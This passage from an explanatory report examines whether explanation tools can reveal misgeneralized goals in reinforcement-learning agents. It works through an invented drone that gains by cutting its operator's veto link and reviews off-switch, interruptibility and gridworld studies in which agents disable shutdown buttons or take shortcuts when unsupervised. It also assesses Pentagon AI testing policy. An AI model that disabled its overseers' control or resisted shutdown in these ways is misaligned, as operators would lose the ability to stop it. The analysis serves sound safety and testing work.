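In the Ms. Pac-Man study and the earlier hint-pixel and blind-ship experiments, people were told roughly what kind of thing to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when investigators don't know. They worked with image classifiers, so no goals were involved, but the problem is much like that of the coin and the wall, because a spurious cue accompanies the right answer in the training data without having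 any real connection to it.

The researchers planted three cues: a hospital tag on X-rays, a pattern of stripes, and a slight blur in the background. They arranged the training data so that each cue appeared with one particular answer. They counted a model as flawed only if it switched to that answer more than 85% of the time when they added the cue to other images, and as sound only if it did so less than 10% of the time.

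When the investigator knew about the tag and looked at images that contained it, the attribution maps highlighted it, but they also tended to highlight it for models that didn't use it. None of the methods reliably detected the blur, even when the investigator knew about it.

When the investigator didn't know about the cue and looked only at images without it, the methods couldn't conclusively show that anything was wrong. An X-ray without a tag gives them no tag to highlight, just as an ordinary CoinRun level has no misplaced coin. The maps still contained some information. For models that estimated a child's bone age, maps from the flawed and sound models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 under three of the four attribution methods, which is only a weak resemblance by Adebayo and colleagues' rule of thumb. But a tester with only one model couldn't make this comparison, and the difference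 wouldn't reveal the tag anyway.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The table shows the median ratings for a flawed model.

| Explanation shown | No warning about cues | Warned about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
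| Effect of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people warier, but none led people to reject the flawed model unless they had been warned. Even then, they rejected it only when they saw the effect of named concepts, a method that requires someone to name the suspicious concept first. Some of the wariness was also indiscriminate, since people who saw influential training images without a warning gave the sound model a 3 as well.

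*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some post-hoc methods may be able to detect unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing very different kinds of explanation on this task. The dispute is about how much information the explanations contain, and a method could score well while people still fail to notice the problem. Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with people is therefore more relevant evidence for DARPA's test operator.

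### What the impossibility theorems prove

Some attribution methods have a more fundamental problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that are complete and linear, including two of the most popular, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. These methods give each feature of an input x a number Φⱼ. A method is complete if the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for x and its average output over a set of comparison inputs X:

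Σⱼ Φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

A feature attribution method is linear if, whenever a model's output is the sum of separate effects of its features, the number the method gives each feature depends only on that feature's own effect.

Suppose, for example, that a model has a single feature, and that its output is 5 for the present input and averages 3 over the comparison inputs. Completeness then requires the feature's attribution to be 2. But the output could be either rising or falling as the feature increases from its present value, because the model's behavior elsewhere can be adjusted to keep the average at 3. So a positive attribution does not mean that increasing the feature will increase the output.

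The theorem extends this to any two ways a model might behave near x. Suppose an investigator uses the attribution to decide between them. Specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly accepting the first behavior when it is the true one, and sensitivity is the worst-case chance of correctly detecting the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing.

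The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around x, that some of the comparison inputs lie outside the region the investigator is asking about, and that the model belongs to a class flexible enough to behave very differently elsewhere. Neural networks usually meet these conditions, while linear models don't. The guarantee also has to hold for every model in the class, including strange ones that training might never produce, so the researchers also tested the methods on real networks, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no better than guessing on images.

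The theorem covers only complete methods, which excludes some saliency maps, including the plain gradients that Langosco and colleagues used and Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that gradients reliably show whether a model is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature, but moving a coin across a level is too large a change for that result to apply.

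They also show that direct experiments work. To find out whether a feature affects the output, an investigator can try n random values of it and see whether the output changes. This never gives a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the range of values tried, ε is the smallest effect that counts, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, then 22 tries give a 90% chance of detecting the effect. The cost rises exponentially when several features have to vary together, and in one of their examples, ten features need roughly 20,000 tries. A CoinRun agent sees thousands of pixels, so an investigator can't simply try everything. Someone has to decide to move the coin.

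*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features, such as the coin and the end wall, can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only that equally good models can differ in which feature matters more, and the Lean proof checker has verified it. This is less of a problem for someone investigating a single agent, who would want the ranking to change if the agent had learned something different. It matters more if developers explain one agent and then retrain it, because the new agent could score just as well while relying on the other feature, and the old explanation would no longer apply.

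### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Proving what an agent's goal is may be too much to ask of an explanation, but an explanation can still suggest a hypothesis for someone to check with an intervention test. Atrey and colleagues similarly recommend using saliency maps to explore an agent's behavior but not to explain it. They suggest that researchers write down what the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what behavior should result. For CoinRun, a researcher might write, "The wall is highlighted, so the agent has learned to recognize the end of the level and will run there wherever the coin is." Moving the coin would test this prediction.

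This is the strongest argument for post-hoc explanations, and some evidence supports it. The highlighted score in Amidar was a real clue, as were the hint pixels in Greydanus and colleagues' experiment. False alarms also do little harm if a test takes only a few minutes in a simulator.

The danger is that an explanation will falsely reassure people. Suppose a tool raises the right suspicion about three of ten flawed agents. The tool is useful if people test all ten anyway and use it to decide what to try first. It could be worse than nothing if they stop testing the other seven because the explanations look fine, as the 2020 map of the CoinRun agent did.

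Developers can also form hypotheses about a learned goal without explanations. Langosco and colleagues didn't need a saliency map to think of moving the coin, because they knew it had always been in the same place during training. A developer could list everything that never changed in training and then change those things one at a time.

Armstrong and colleagues partly automated this idea. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, learned from rewarded and unrewarded situations in ordinary levels, then processed images from 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any rewards for them. It produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to getting the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end. A person could then look at a typical high-scoring image for each and choose the intended function. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in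 71.7% of new levels, compared with 59.1% for a standard agent and 55.5% for a simple policy that kept moving or jumping to the right.

Glancing at two pictures was enough to resolve the ambiguity. But besides the training data, the algorithm needed images of levels with the coin in the wrong place. It identified the goals that training had left open, so an investigator would still have to test an existing agent to see which of them it had learned.

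Some recent research on goal misgeneralization also relies on behavior. Brown and Young tried to predict what agents would pursue from how they had been trained, and tested each agent in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* scores agents on both the intended goal and the suspected wrong one, to rule out a mere loss of skill. Neither paper tests whether an explanation would have helped a person discover what an agent was pursuing. Researchers have since tested this more directly by hiding goals in language models.

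In a fair trial of explanation tools, the comparison group should get the training levels, a simulator, and a list of everything that stayed the same across those levels. A group given nothing in place of the explanation would be too weak a comparison.

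## A worked example: explaining a drone that gains by cutting its operator's link

The drone in this example is invented. It is a simplified version of the drone in Hamilton's story, with numbers small enough to check by hand.

### When cutting the link pays

The drone earns 10 points for each target it destroys and has time to attack N targets per mission. An operator approves or vetoes each strike over a radio link, and a veto locks the weapon for that target. On average, the operator vetoes a share v of the targets. The drone can also cut the link, which takes as long as attacking one target and ends the vetoes. The reward function does not penalize cutting the link.

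A drone that obeys scores 10N(1 − v) on average, and one that cuts the link at the start scores 10(N − 1). Cutting is better when

vN > 1

which means that the operator would veto more than one target during the mission. If v is 0.3, the scores are:

| Targets in the mission | Obey | Cut the link |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 20 |
| 4 | 28 | 30 |
| 10 | 70 | 90 |

If every test mission has three targets, a drone that maximizes its average score will obey its operator every time, however often the testers repeat the mission. But if it tries both obeying and cutting the link on missions with one, two and three targets, it could learn that obeying earns 7, 14 and 21 points and cutting earns 0, 10 and 20. If it extends both patterns to ten targets, it will cut the link on its first long mission. A real network might not extrapolate so neatly, but the shield-collecting agent trained by Shah and colleagues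 also went wrong when only the length of the episode changed.

A stricter operator would expose the drone sooner. If the operator vetoed 40% of targets, obeying would earn 18 points in the short mission, while cutting the link would still earn 20.

A fixed penalty for cutting the link stops the drone only if it exceeds what the drone gains by cutting, which is 10(vN − 1) points. That gain is 20 with ten targets and 50 with twenty, so a penalty of 30 would prevent the cut in the first case but not in the second. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a similar problem in a simulation where a "child" agent can spend one step switching off the "mother" that supervises it. In the paper's training world, the child does so if its reward for caring for her is less than about 0.82 times its own reward. To prevent this, the reward for care would have to grow with the child's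 own reward.

### What explanations would show

Reward decomposition is a promising method here because it deals with what the agent expects to gain. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, set out a version of it with support from the same DARPA award as Oregon State's Atari experiments. Many agents learn a value Q(s, a), the future reward they expect if they take action a in situation s and then follow their policy. Designers who want a decomposition name several types of reward before training, and the agent learns a separate value for each type c:

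Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

To explain why the agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂, the method subtracts one set of values from the other:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

The result is a bar chart with one bar for each type of reward. If there are too many bars to take in, a "minimal sufficient explanation" keeps only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, and the disadvantages that make each of those advantages necessary.

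If "targets destroyed" is the only type the drone's designers name, the chart has a single bar. It favors obeying by 1 point in the three-target mission and cutting by 20 points in the ten-target mission. But the designers could also separate targets the operator would approve from those the operator would veto, which a simulator can keep track of even after the drone cuts the link. Assuming that the target the drone gives up is a random one, the average values would be:

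| Mission and action | Targets the operator would approve | Targets the operator would veto | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 targets, obey | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| 3 targets, cut | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| 10 targets, obey | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 10 targets, cut | 63 | 27 | 90 |

In the long mission, the only points in favor of cutting the link are the 27 from targets the operator would veto. In the short mission, the drone obeys, but the chart still shows 6 points in favor of cutting. A tester could therefore see the incentive without seeing the drone act on it.

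But the tester has to compare obeying the operator with cutting the link. Someone who asks why the drone attacked one target before another will get a chart about those two targets. Juozapaitis and colleagues' software lets users compare any two actions, which is easy in their small gridworld with four moves. In Hamilton's story, though, no action is labeled "cut the link". The drone attacks a communications tower much as it would attack any other target, so the tester would have to know which strike to ask about.

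A saliency map would be harder to interpret. Suppose it uses Greydanus and colleagues' formula to measure how much the drone's scores for obeying and cutting change when the number of targets on its display changes. With three targets, the scores are 21 for obeying and 20 for cutting. Adding a target raises them to 28 and 30, so the saliency is ½ × (7² + 10²) = 74.5. Removing one instead lowers them to 14 and 10, and the saliency is again 74.5. Adding a target makes the drone cut the link and removing one makes it less likely to, but the map can't show this difference because squaring the changes removes their direction. The map would probably highlight the link too, but that could mean either that the drone is waiting for orders or that it is about to cut the link.

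A counterfactual explanation could be the most revealing kind in the short mission, because the drone would cut the link if there were one more target. In the long mission, the drone would obey if the operator vetoed fewer than one target in ten. Here too, someone has to choose cutting the link as the alternative action, and an image generator trained on three-target missions might not be able to draw a fourth target.

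*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) presents a newer method that predicts the outcomes at each future step, both for the action the agent chose and for those it rejected. The method could answer "Why not cut the link?" by forecasting the strikes that would follow.

Some evidence suggests that decomposition can reveal an agent's priorities. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft. The agents earned points for landing safely, lost points for crashing, and received "shaping" rewards for behavior such as staying close to the landing pad and not going too fast. They learned to land safely, so their behavior gave no sign of a problem, but the charts showed that the shaping rewards determined almost all their decisions. The crash penalty had little effect even near the ground, where the researchers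 thought avoiding a crash should matter most. This is close to discovering that an agent is pursuing a stand-in for the intended goal, although the designers had already named the stand-ins.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

So far, the drone's reward function has been at fault. Suppose the designers correct it so that the drone earns 10 points for an authorized strike, meaning one on a target the operator would approve, and loses 20 for an unauthorized one. But throughout training, the simulated operator approves every target. The goals "destroy authorized targets" and "destroy targets" then earn the same points, and the drone could learn either.

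Asking about the link in a long mission no longer shows which goal the drone has learned. If the operator vetoes nothing, a ten-target mission is worth 100 points with the link and 90 without it under either goal. The explanation is therefore the same for both goals, that cutting the link would waste time.

The drone then goes into service with an operator who vetoes 30% of targets. A drone that had never encountered a veto might not know what one does, in which case it would have no reason to cut the link. To make the case harder, assume that it plans ahead using an accurate model of its equipment, which predicts that a veto will lock the weapon and that cutting the link will prevent vetoes. If its goal is to destroy targets, it expects to destroy seven by obeying and nine by cutting the link, so it cuts the link. These are the values it might predict for a ten-target mission, next to the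 points it would actually receive:

| | Obey | Cut the link |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, authorized strikes | 70 | 90 |
| Predicted, unauthorized strikes | 0 | 0 |
| Actual, authorized strikes | 70 | 63 |
| Actual, unauthorized strikes | 0 | −54 |

The drone scores 9 points when it could have scored 70. This low score is why its behavior counts as goal misgeneralization, unlike that of the first drone, which scored more by cutting the link.

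The designers have named the right category this time, but the explanation is still wrong. No unauthorized strike happened in training, so the part of the network that predicts the penalty was trained only on zeros and will probably keep predicting zero. Someone reading the chart would conclude that the drone cuts the link to carry out more authorized strikes. But the label "authorized" comes from the designers' reward function, and the drone may not distinguish authorized from unauthorized strikes when it chooses what to attack.

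Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting, their method learns the correct value for each type of reward. But the proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, and this drone has never had the chance to attack a vetoed target.

In an experiment at Oregon State, an agent made the opposite error by expecting too many penalties. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues showed 124 people the agent playing a simple strategy game (*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 2019). Participants saw bars for six types of reward, saliency maps, both, or neither. The bars often showed large expected penalties for harming friendly units, even for actions that attacked enemies. Yet the trained agent never seemed to attack friendly units unless it had no other option. It had learned its reward estimates while still making random moves, some of which hit friendly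 units, and those estimates no longer matched its behavior.

Only eight people noticed this "paranoia", and all of them had seen the reward bars. People who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither, but none of the explanations consistently helped people predict its next move. On three of the 14 decisions, people who saw both kinds made the worst predictions and people who saw neither made the best. Some people who saw both kinds complained about too much information.

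### A test that separates the two goals

Introducing vetoes is the equivalent of moving the coin in CoinRun, but some missions with vetoes still wouldn't distinguish the drone's two possible goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the intended one. A three-target mission with 30% vetoes is non-distinguishing because obeying is best for both goals. A ten-target mission distinguishes them because the drone loses 61 points by pursuing the wrong goal.

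A simpler test works for missions of any length. The testers keep the vetoes but disconnect the lock, so a veto is only a message. If the operator vetoes three of ten targets, a drone with the intended goal will strike the other seven and score 70. A drone whose goal is to destroy targets will strike all ten and score 70 − 60 = 10. This removes the barrier that made the two goals look the same, as making the wall permeable does in CoinRun.

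The testers would also have to check that the drone can recognize a veto, since it might attack vetoed targets only because it lacks that skill. They could reconnect the lock and see whether the drone skips vetoed targets to save time. If it skips them when the lock works and attacks them when it doesn't, it recognizes a veto but doesn't treat it as a reason to hold fire. The testers could then run a long mission in which the drone is able to cut its operator's link, to see whether it does.

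Once they know about the problem, the designers can add vetoes to the training missions, but it's hard to say how many they need. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, they found that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in the level. But a maze agent trained by Langosco and colleagues, which had learned to go to the corner where its cheese always was, kept relying on location until the cheese appeared across quite a large region. If only 1% of the drone's training missions were ten-target missions with vetoes, the wrong goal would lower its score by about 0.6 points per mission on average, which ordinary training could easily fail to correct.

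### Tests available by 2017

By the end of 2017, an XAI team that wanted to study such a drone could have drawn on three published works about switching agents off.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyze a robot that can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human decide. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is.

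Suppose the drone assigns a probability of 0.7 to a strike being worth 10 to the operator and 0.3 to it being worth −20. Striking without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it asks and the operator always decides correctly, only the good strikes go ahead, so asking is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The drone therefore gains 6 points per target by keeping the link. But if it assigns a probability of 1 to every strike being worth 10, it treats the operator's vetoes as mistakes. The operator still vetoes 30% of strikes, so by the drone's estimate asking is worth 7 on average and striking without asking is worth 10. It then gains 3 points per target by cutting the link.

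Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it gains if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Human error weakens its reason to defer. If the operator is wrong a fraction e of the time, asking is worth 7 − 13e to the uncertain drone, so it should keep asking unless the operator is wrong more than about 46% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and calls some of the original assumptions about them typically unrealistic.

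The game assumes that the robot already aims to serve the human, but we don't know whether a trained drone does. A drone that has learned "destroy targets" will behave like the robot that is certain of its objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that in their model, the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's use of the off switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and decide for itself.

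In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) assume that the reward function is correct and look for ways to stop an agent from learning to avoid interruptions. In their example, a robot earns more by carrying boxes in from outside than by sorting them indoors. But when it rains, people have to shut it down and bring it in, so it may learn to stay indoors.

They propose treating an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own behavior, so that it doesn't appear to be part of the task. Whether this works depends on the learning algorithm. Sarsa, a variant of which produced the "paranoid" reward bars, updates its estimates toward

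r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action the agent takes there and γ is a discount on future reward. If an interruption forces a bad action, the estimate falls. Q-learning instead uses the best action available:

r + γ max_a Q(s′, a)

Interruptions then don't lower the estimate. A Q-learning version of the first drone would value a ten-target mission as if the operator would never veto another strike. Its estimate would be 100 points with the link and 90 without it, so it would not cut the link.

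The proof for Q-learning covers long-run behavior and assumes the agent keeps exploring every option. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all algorithms can easily be made safe in this way, including those that search for a policy directly. The result also doesn't show that an agent has learned the right goal. An interruptible drone could hold fire at every veto and still treat a vetoed target as worth 10 points.

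In the off-switch environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, by Leike and colleagues, A2C learned to press the button. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the detour to the button lowers the score by only 4 points compared with an uninterrupted direct run. Because the detour also avoids an even chance of ending on −100, the agent has a much stronger incentive to press the button than the invented drone has to cut its link.

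In another of the gridworlds, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only if a supervisor is present. Both algorithms that Leike and colleagues tested learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. When Çağatan and Zhao gave a text version to four language models, all of them favored the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there.

These two gridworlds are the same in training and testing, so they can reveal a flawed reward function but not a goal that misgeneralizes in a new situation. Leike and colleagues included one level that changes after training, in which a bridge across a lava lake moves. Their agents ran into the lava or repeatedly bumped into a wall, which is a loss of skill. None of the gridworlds combines an off-switch with a change of circumstances, as the drone example does.

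Later researchers have built more elaborate shutdown tests. In *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), an agent can disable two shutdown tiles or refuse to shut down, and the results cover cases where neither, one or both tiles are disabled. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who train gridworld agents to have no preference between longer and shorter episodes, so that they have less reason to resist shutdown. This training wouldn't necessarily stop the invented drone from cutting its link, because its mission lasts equally long either way.

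In November 2017, six months after DARPA's program began, Leike and colleagues warned that tests can reveal a problem but can't prove there isn't one. They wanted to complement testing with other techniques, including interpretability, which they said had "yet to be developed for deep RL".

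## What defense responsible-AI guidance requires

In Wood's argument, testing and human control are the safeguard against a misbehaving weapon, whatever goal it has learned. The Pentagon has written both into policy. Its rules are based on five ethical principles that the Secretary of Defense adopted on 21 February 2020: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A strategy, a toolkit for developers and a revised weapons directive followed.

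### Traceable, reliable and governable

The first two principles concern human judgment and unintended bias, and the other three are more relevant to wrong goals. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) reprints all five.

"Traceable" means that the relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how people developed and use it, with auditable data sources and design procedures. Staff could have all this for the CoinRun agent and still not know its goal, but the records would show that the coin never moved in training, which is the clue an investigator needs. Good training records, if someone checks them for such clues, may therefore do more to expose a misgeneralized goal than an explanation of the agent's decisions would.

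"Reliable" means that an AI system has "explicit, well-defined uses" and that the Pentagon tests it within those uses throughout its life. How much this helps depends on how the defined use compares with the training distribution. If the defined use is levels with the coin at the far right, the CoinRun agent will pass every test and do no harm. If it is any level with a coin, a fair sample of test levels will quickly reveal the agent's wrong goal. A wrong goal is most likely to go undetected when the defined use is wider than the training distribution but the tests aren't. Comparing training records with the defined use would reveal the mismatch, but the principles don't call for that comparison.

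"Governable" is the principle most relevant to Hamilton's drone. It requires that AI systems be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and that people be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior." This assumes that the system does something unintended, somebody notices, and somebody then switches it off. That would work for an agent that runs past coins, but not for a drone whose first unintended act is to destroy the link that carries the command to switch off.

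### From principles to tasks

In June 2022 the Department of Defense (2022) published its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which turns the principles into tasks and assigns each task to an office. The department assigned the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), who coordinates its AI policy, to develop a testing framework with the Pentagon's research office and DOT&E, the operational test office. The framework was to include guidance on turning the principles into "testable conjectures".

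One testable conjecture for "governable" would be that a system never acts to make its own deactivation less likely, even when doing so would improve its score. The pathway doesn't propose any conjectures, so whether anyone would test this one depended on who wrote the framework.

The CDAO also had to provide tools that detect "natural degradation" of AI systems and attacks on them. Neither category fits goal misgeneralization well. The CoinRun agent had not degraded, since it was doing what it had learned to do, and nobody had attacked it. A separate research task covered new methods of testing AI, which could include tests of learned goals but didn't require them.

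Other tasks concern control after a system enters service. Vendors and developers must give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. Acquisition offices must monitor performance and set up ways for operators to report changes in performance, "emergent behavior, and/or disengagement." These reports depend on what operators can see. If a drone destroyed its own communications link, its operator might report only that contact was lost, and in a war enemy jamming would be the obvious explanation.

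The Responsible AI Toolkit followed in 2023. Johnson and Hanna's (2024) slides, *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*, describe it as a web application that takes a project team through its risks and points it to more than 70 tools. The team starts with the Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR), which treats risk as a function of likelihood and consequence. It then works through SHIELD, a sequence of six kinds of activity, and records each problem as a "statement of concern" to follow for the rest of the project. The slides give explainability tools as an example of software that can help developers and testers.

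A developer could use this process to deal with an overseer-removal incentive. The team would record that the drone might gain by losing its operator, and would have to track the concern until it was resolved. But someone has to think of the concern first and then estimate how likely the drone is to act on the incentive, and Clark's argument leaves that likelihood open. A team that enters a tiny likelihood because it has never seen the behavior will get a low risk score, however bad the consequence.

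Johnson and Hanna planned further versions of the toolkit for generative AI and for reviews under the weapons directive. The Pentagon released a generative-AI toolkit in December 2024. Large language models make the "reliable" principle harder to apply, because their main attraction is that people can use them for almost anything.

### What the weapons directive requires

Directive 3000.09 has more force than the toolkit because a weapon can't properly enter service without meeting it. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which should engage only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't require a person to control every strike. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites the defense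 analyst Kelley Sayler's explanation that a human could assess the situation, decide to deploy the weapon and then let it operate by itself.

Both kinds of weapon must also go through realistic testing, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior." This is the closest the directive comes to requiring a search for goal misgeneralization. The glossary doesn't define emergent behavior, and the requirement is awkward to meet because testers have to look for something nobody anticipated. A conscientious team could read it as a reason to give a drone the chance to attack its own communications tower, while another could fly the drone on a hundred ordinary missions, find nothing odd and report the analysis as done.

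The directive makes the military services responsible for testing. DOT&E sets standards for operational tests and evaluates the weapons it oversees, while the CDAO issues guidance on testing AI. For many autonomous weapons, three senior officials must approve the project before formal development, and three must approve it again before the weapon enters service. At the second review, they check, among other things, that operators have clear procedures for deactivating the system and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior.

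Hamilton's drone would probably not have needed this senior review. Its operator had the final say on each strike, which would make it semi-autonomous. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the review if they aren't intended to act autonomously in any mode. The drone would become an autonomous weapon in practice when it destroyed the tower, but nobody would have intended that. The drone would still have to pass the ordinary tests.

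The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities or systems that aren't weapons. A separate AI system that managed the radio network carrying the operator's vetoes would be exempt, even though it could cut the operator off as effectively as a missile could.

Some of the directive's other provisions are well suited to addressing goal misgeneralization. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change enough to fall outside the original approval. The services must also watch for changes in the design or environment that call for more testing. A policy like this could have revealed the CoinRun agent's misgeneralization, because anyone proposing to use the agent in levels with the coin in a different place would have had to test it in those levels.

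It is less likely to catch an agent like Shah and colleagues' shield collector, which went wrong only when episodes got longer, because a reviewer could reasonably regard a longer mission as the same mission. That judgment would be a serious mistake for the invented drone, which has an incentive to cut the link only when the operator would veto more than one target.

The directive also requires a weapon's technology and data to be open to inspection and audit, and "explainable by relevant personnel". It doesn't require staff to explain what goal a trained policy is pursuing, and DARPA's user measures didn't require such an explanation either.

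### Searching for six terms

The table shows which of these texts use the terms "reward hacking", "specification gaming", "misalignment", "emergent behavior", "loss of control" and "resistance to shutdown", including close variants such as "misaligned". It covers the principles, the directive, the toolkit slides, and the parts of the pathway on governance, testing, acquisition and requirements. It also covers the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in which President Trump set out a new policy on AI for national security. It doesn't cover the toolkits' own questions or the manuals testers use to carry out the directive.

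| Text | Terms found | Closest thing to a test for a wrong goal | Who must do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles, 2020 | None | Testing within defined uses | The department as a whole |
| Department of Defense, pathway, 2022 | Emergent behavior | A testing framework with "testable conjectures" | CDAO, with the research office and DOT&E |
| Department of Defense, directive, 2023 | Emergent behavior | Analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior | Military services, with DOT&E evaluating weapons it oversees |
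| Johnson and Hanna, toolkit slides, 2024 | None | Risk assessment, with no particular test | Project teams |
| White House, memorandum, 2026 | None | Standard test methods, still to be written when the memo came out | Secretary of War, through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence |

The missing terms matter less because the directive covers the same outcomes in military language. It defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't intend as targets. This includes a strike on the operator or on a vetoed target. The directive exists to make such events rare, whatever their cause.

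The directive's definition of "failure" is also broad. Its examples include coding errors, jamming, enemy cyberattacks and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The list doesn't include a weapon that learned the wrong thing in training, but it is explicitly incomplete, so the Pentagon could fairly say that the directive prohibits what Hamilton's drone did. It is harder to say whether anyone has to look for the cause of such behavior before the weapon fires.

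The 2026 memorandum comes closer to naming that cause, as it is the only text in the table that describes an AI system as pursuing objectives. It says AI systems for national security should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior "to pursue a given set of objectives." It also tells agencies to prioritize research on steerability and controllability.

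However, a definition doesn't provide a way to test a system. The CoinRun agent's reward function was correct, but training still didn't make the agent pursue the coin. The memo's definition of robustness could even favor the wrong agent. Under that definition, a robust system maintains "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including conditions it wasn't intended for. An evaluator who measured performance by targets destroyed would rate the hypothetical drone higher for cutting its link on a long mission.

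None of the memo's four qualities corresponds to "traceable," and the memo doesn't call for explainable AI systems. If the Pentagon rewrites its guidance to match the memo, it could drop the requirement for training records just as it starts asking whether systems pursue the right objectives, when testers would need those records most.

British and NATO policies similarly emphasize people. Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, from November 2024, calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, a professional-development website run by the Australian Army. NATO's principles, written in 2021 and revised in July 2024, call for appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states went further and endorsed "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. All these phrases describe what humans should be able to do, but a learned goal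 could give a machine an incentive to interfere with any of it.

### The test that is missing

An off switch protects people only if the system has no reason or no means to defeat it. None of the texts in the table requires a test of either condition.

The directive does require operators to have clear procedures for deactivating a weapon, and testers would presumably try them. But tests under ordinary conditions can be misleading. Suppose testers order the first invented drone, which has the flawed reward function, to shut down during 50 separate three-target missions, and it obeys every time. If future missions were like those 50, the testers could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 6% of shutdown orders would fail. In a ten-target mission, though, the drone cuts the link before doing anything else, so every order fails.

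The directive also requires weapons to have appropriate "anti-tamper mechanisms", which are meant to prevent interference by unauthorized parties. A drone's own software is an authorized part of the weapon, so it isn't tampering when it fires at a communications tower. The mechanisms might still help incidentally. For example, if enemy hackers can't alter a sealed weapon lock, the drone's software may not be able to alter it either.

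Engineers can also describe deactivation with what the directive calls a state transition matrix, which shows how a system can move from one operating state to another. For the invented drone, the matrix might correctly record that the drone goes from "attacking" to "deactivated" whenever it receives the order. Testers could verify every entry without learning that the drone will prevent the order from arriving.

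A test of the missing condition would not be hard to write. In a simulator, testers would give the weapon a way to block a shutdown order, run missions where blocking the order would raise its score, and record whether it did so. They would then repeat the missions with an operator who never vetoed anything. If the weapon attacked its link to the operator only when vetoes would lower its score, the attacks would probably not be accidents or signs of poor skill. Leike and colleagues' off-switch gridworld was already a very small version of this test.

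To cover goal misgeneralization as well, the testers would have to use the drone's training records to choose missions, and include vetoes if its training had included none. The directive allows all these tests, and a good tester might run them as tests of emergent behavior. But a program could apparently satisfy the directive without running any of them.

### Can engineers keep the switch out of reach?

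Weapons engineers could reply that such a test is unnecessary if the software can't affect the switch. They could also point out that most of the danger in Hamilton's story comes from letting the drone fire at any target. If separate hardware allowed it to fire only inside a mapped area containing no friendly forces, the operator and the tower would be safe whatever the drone had learned. The directive already requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and to stop or request further input if they can't.

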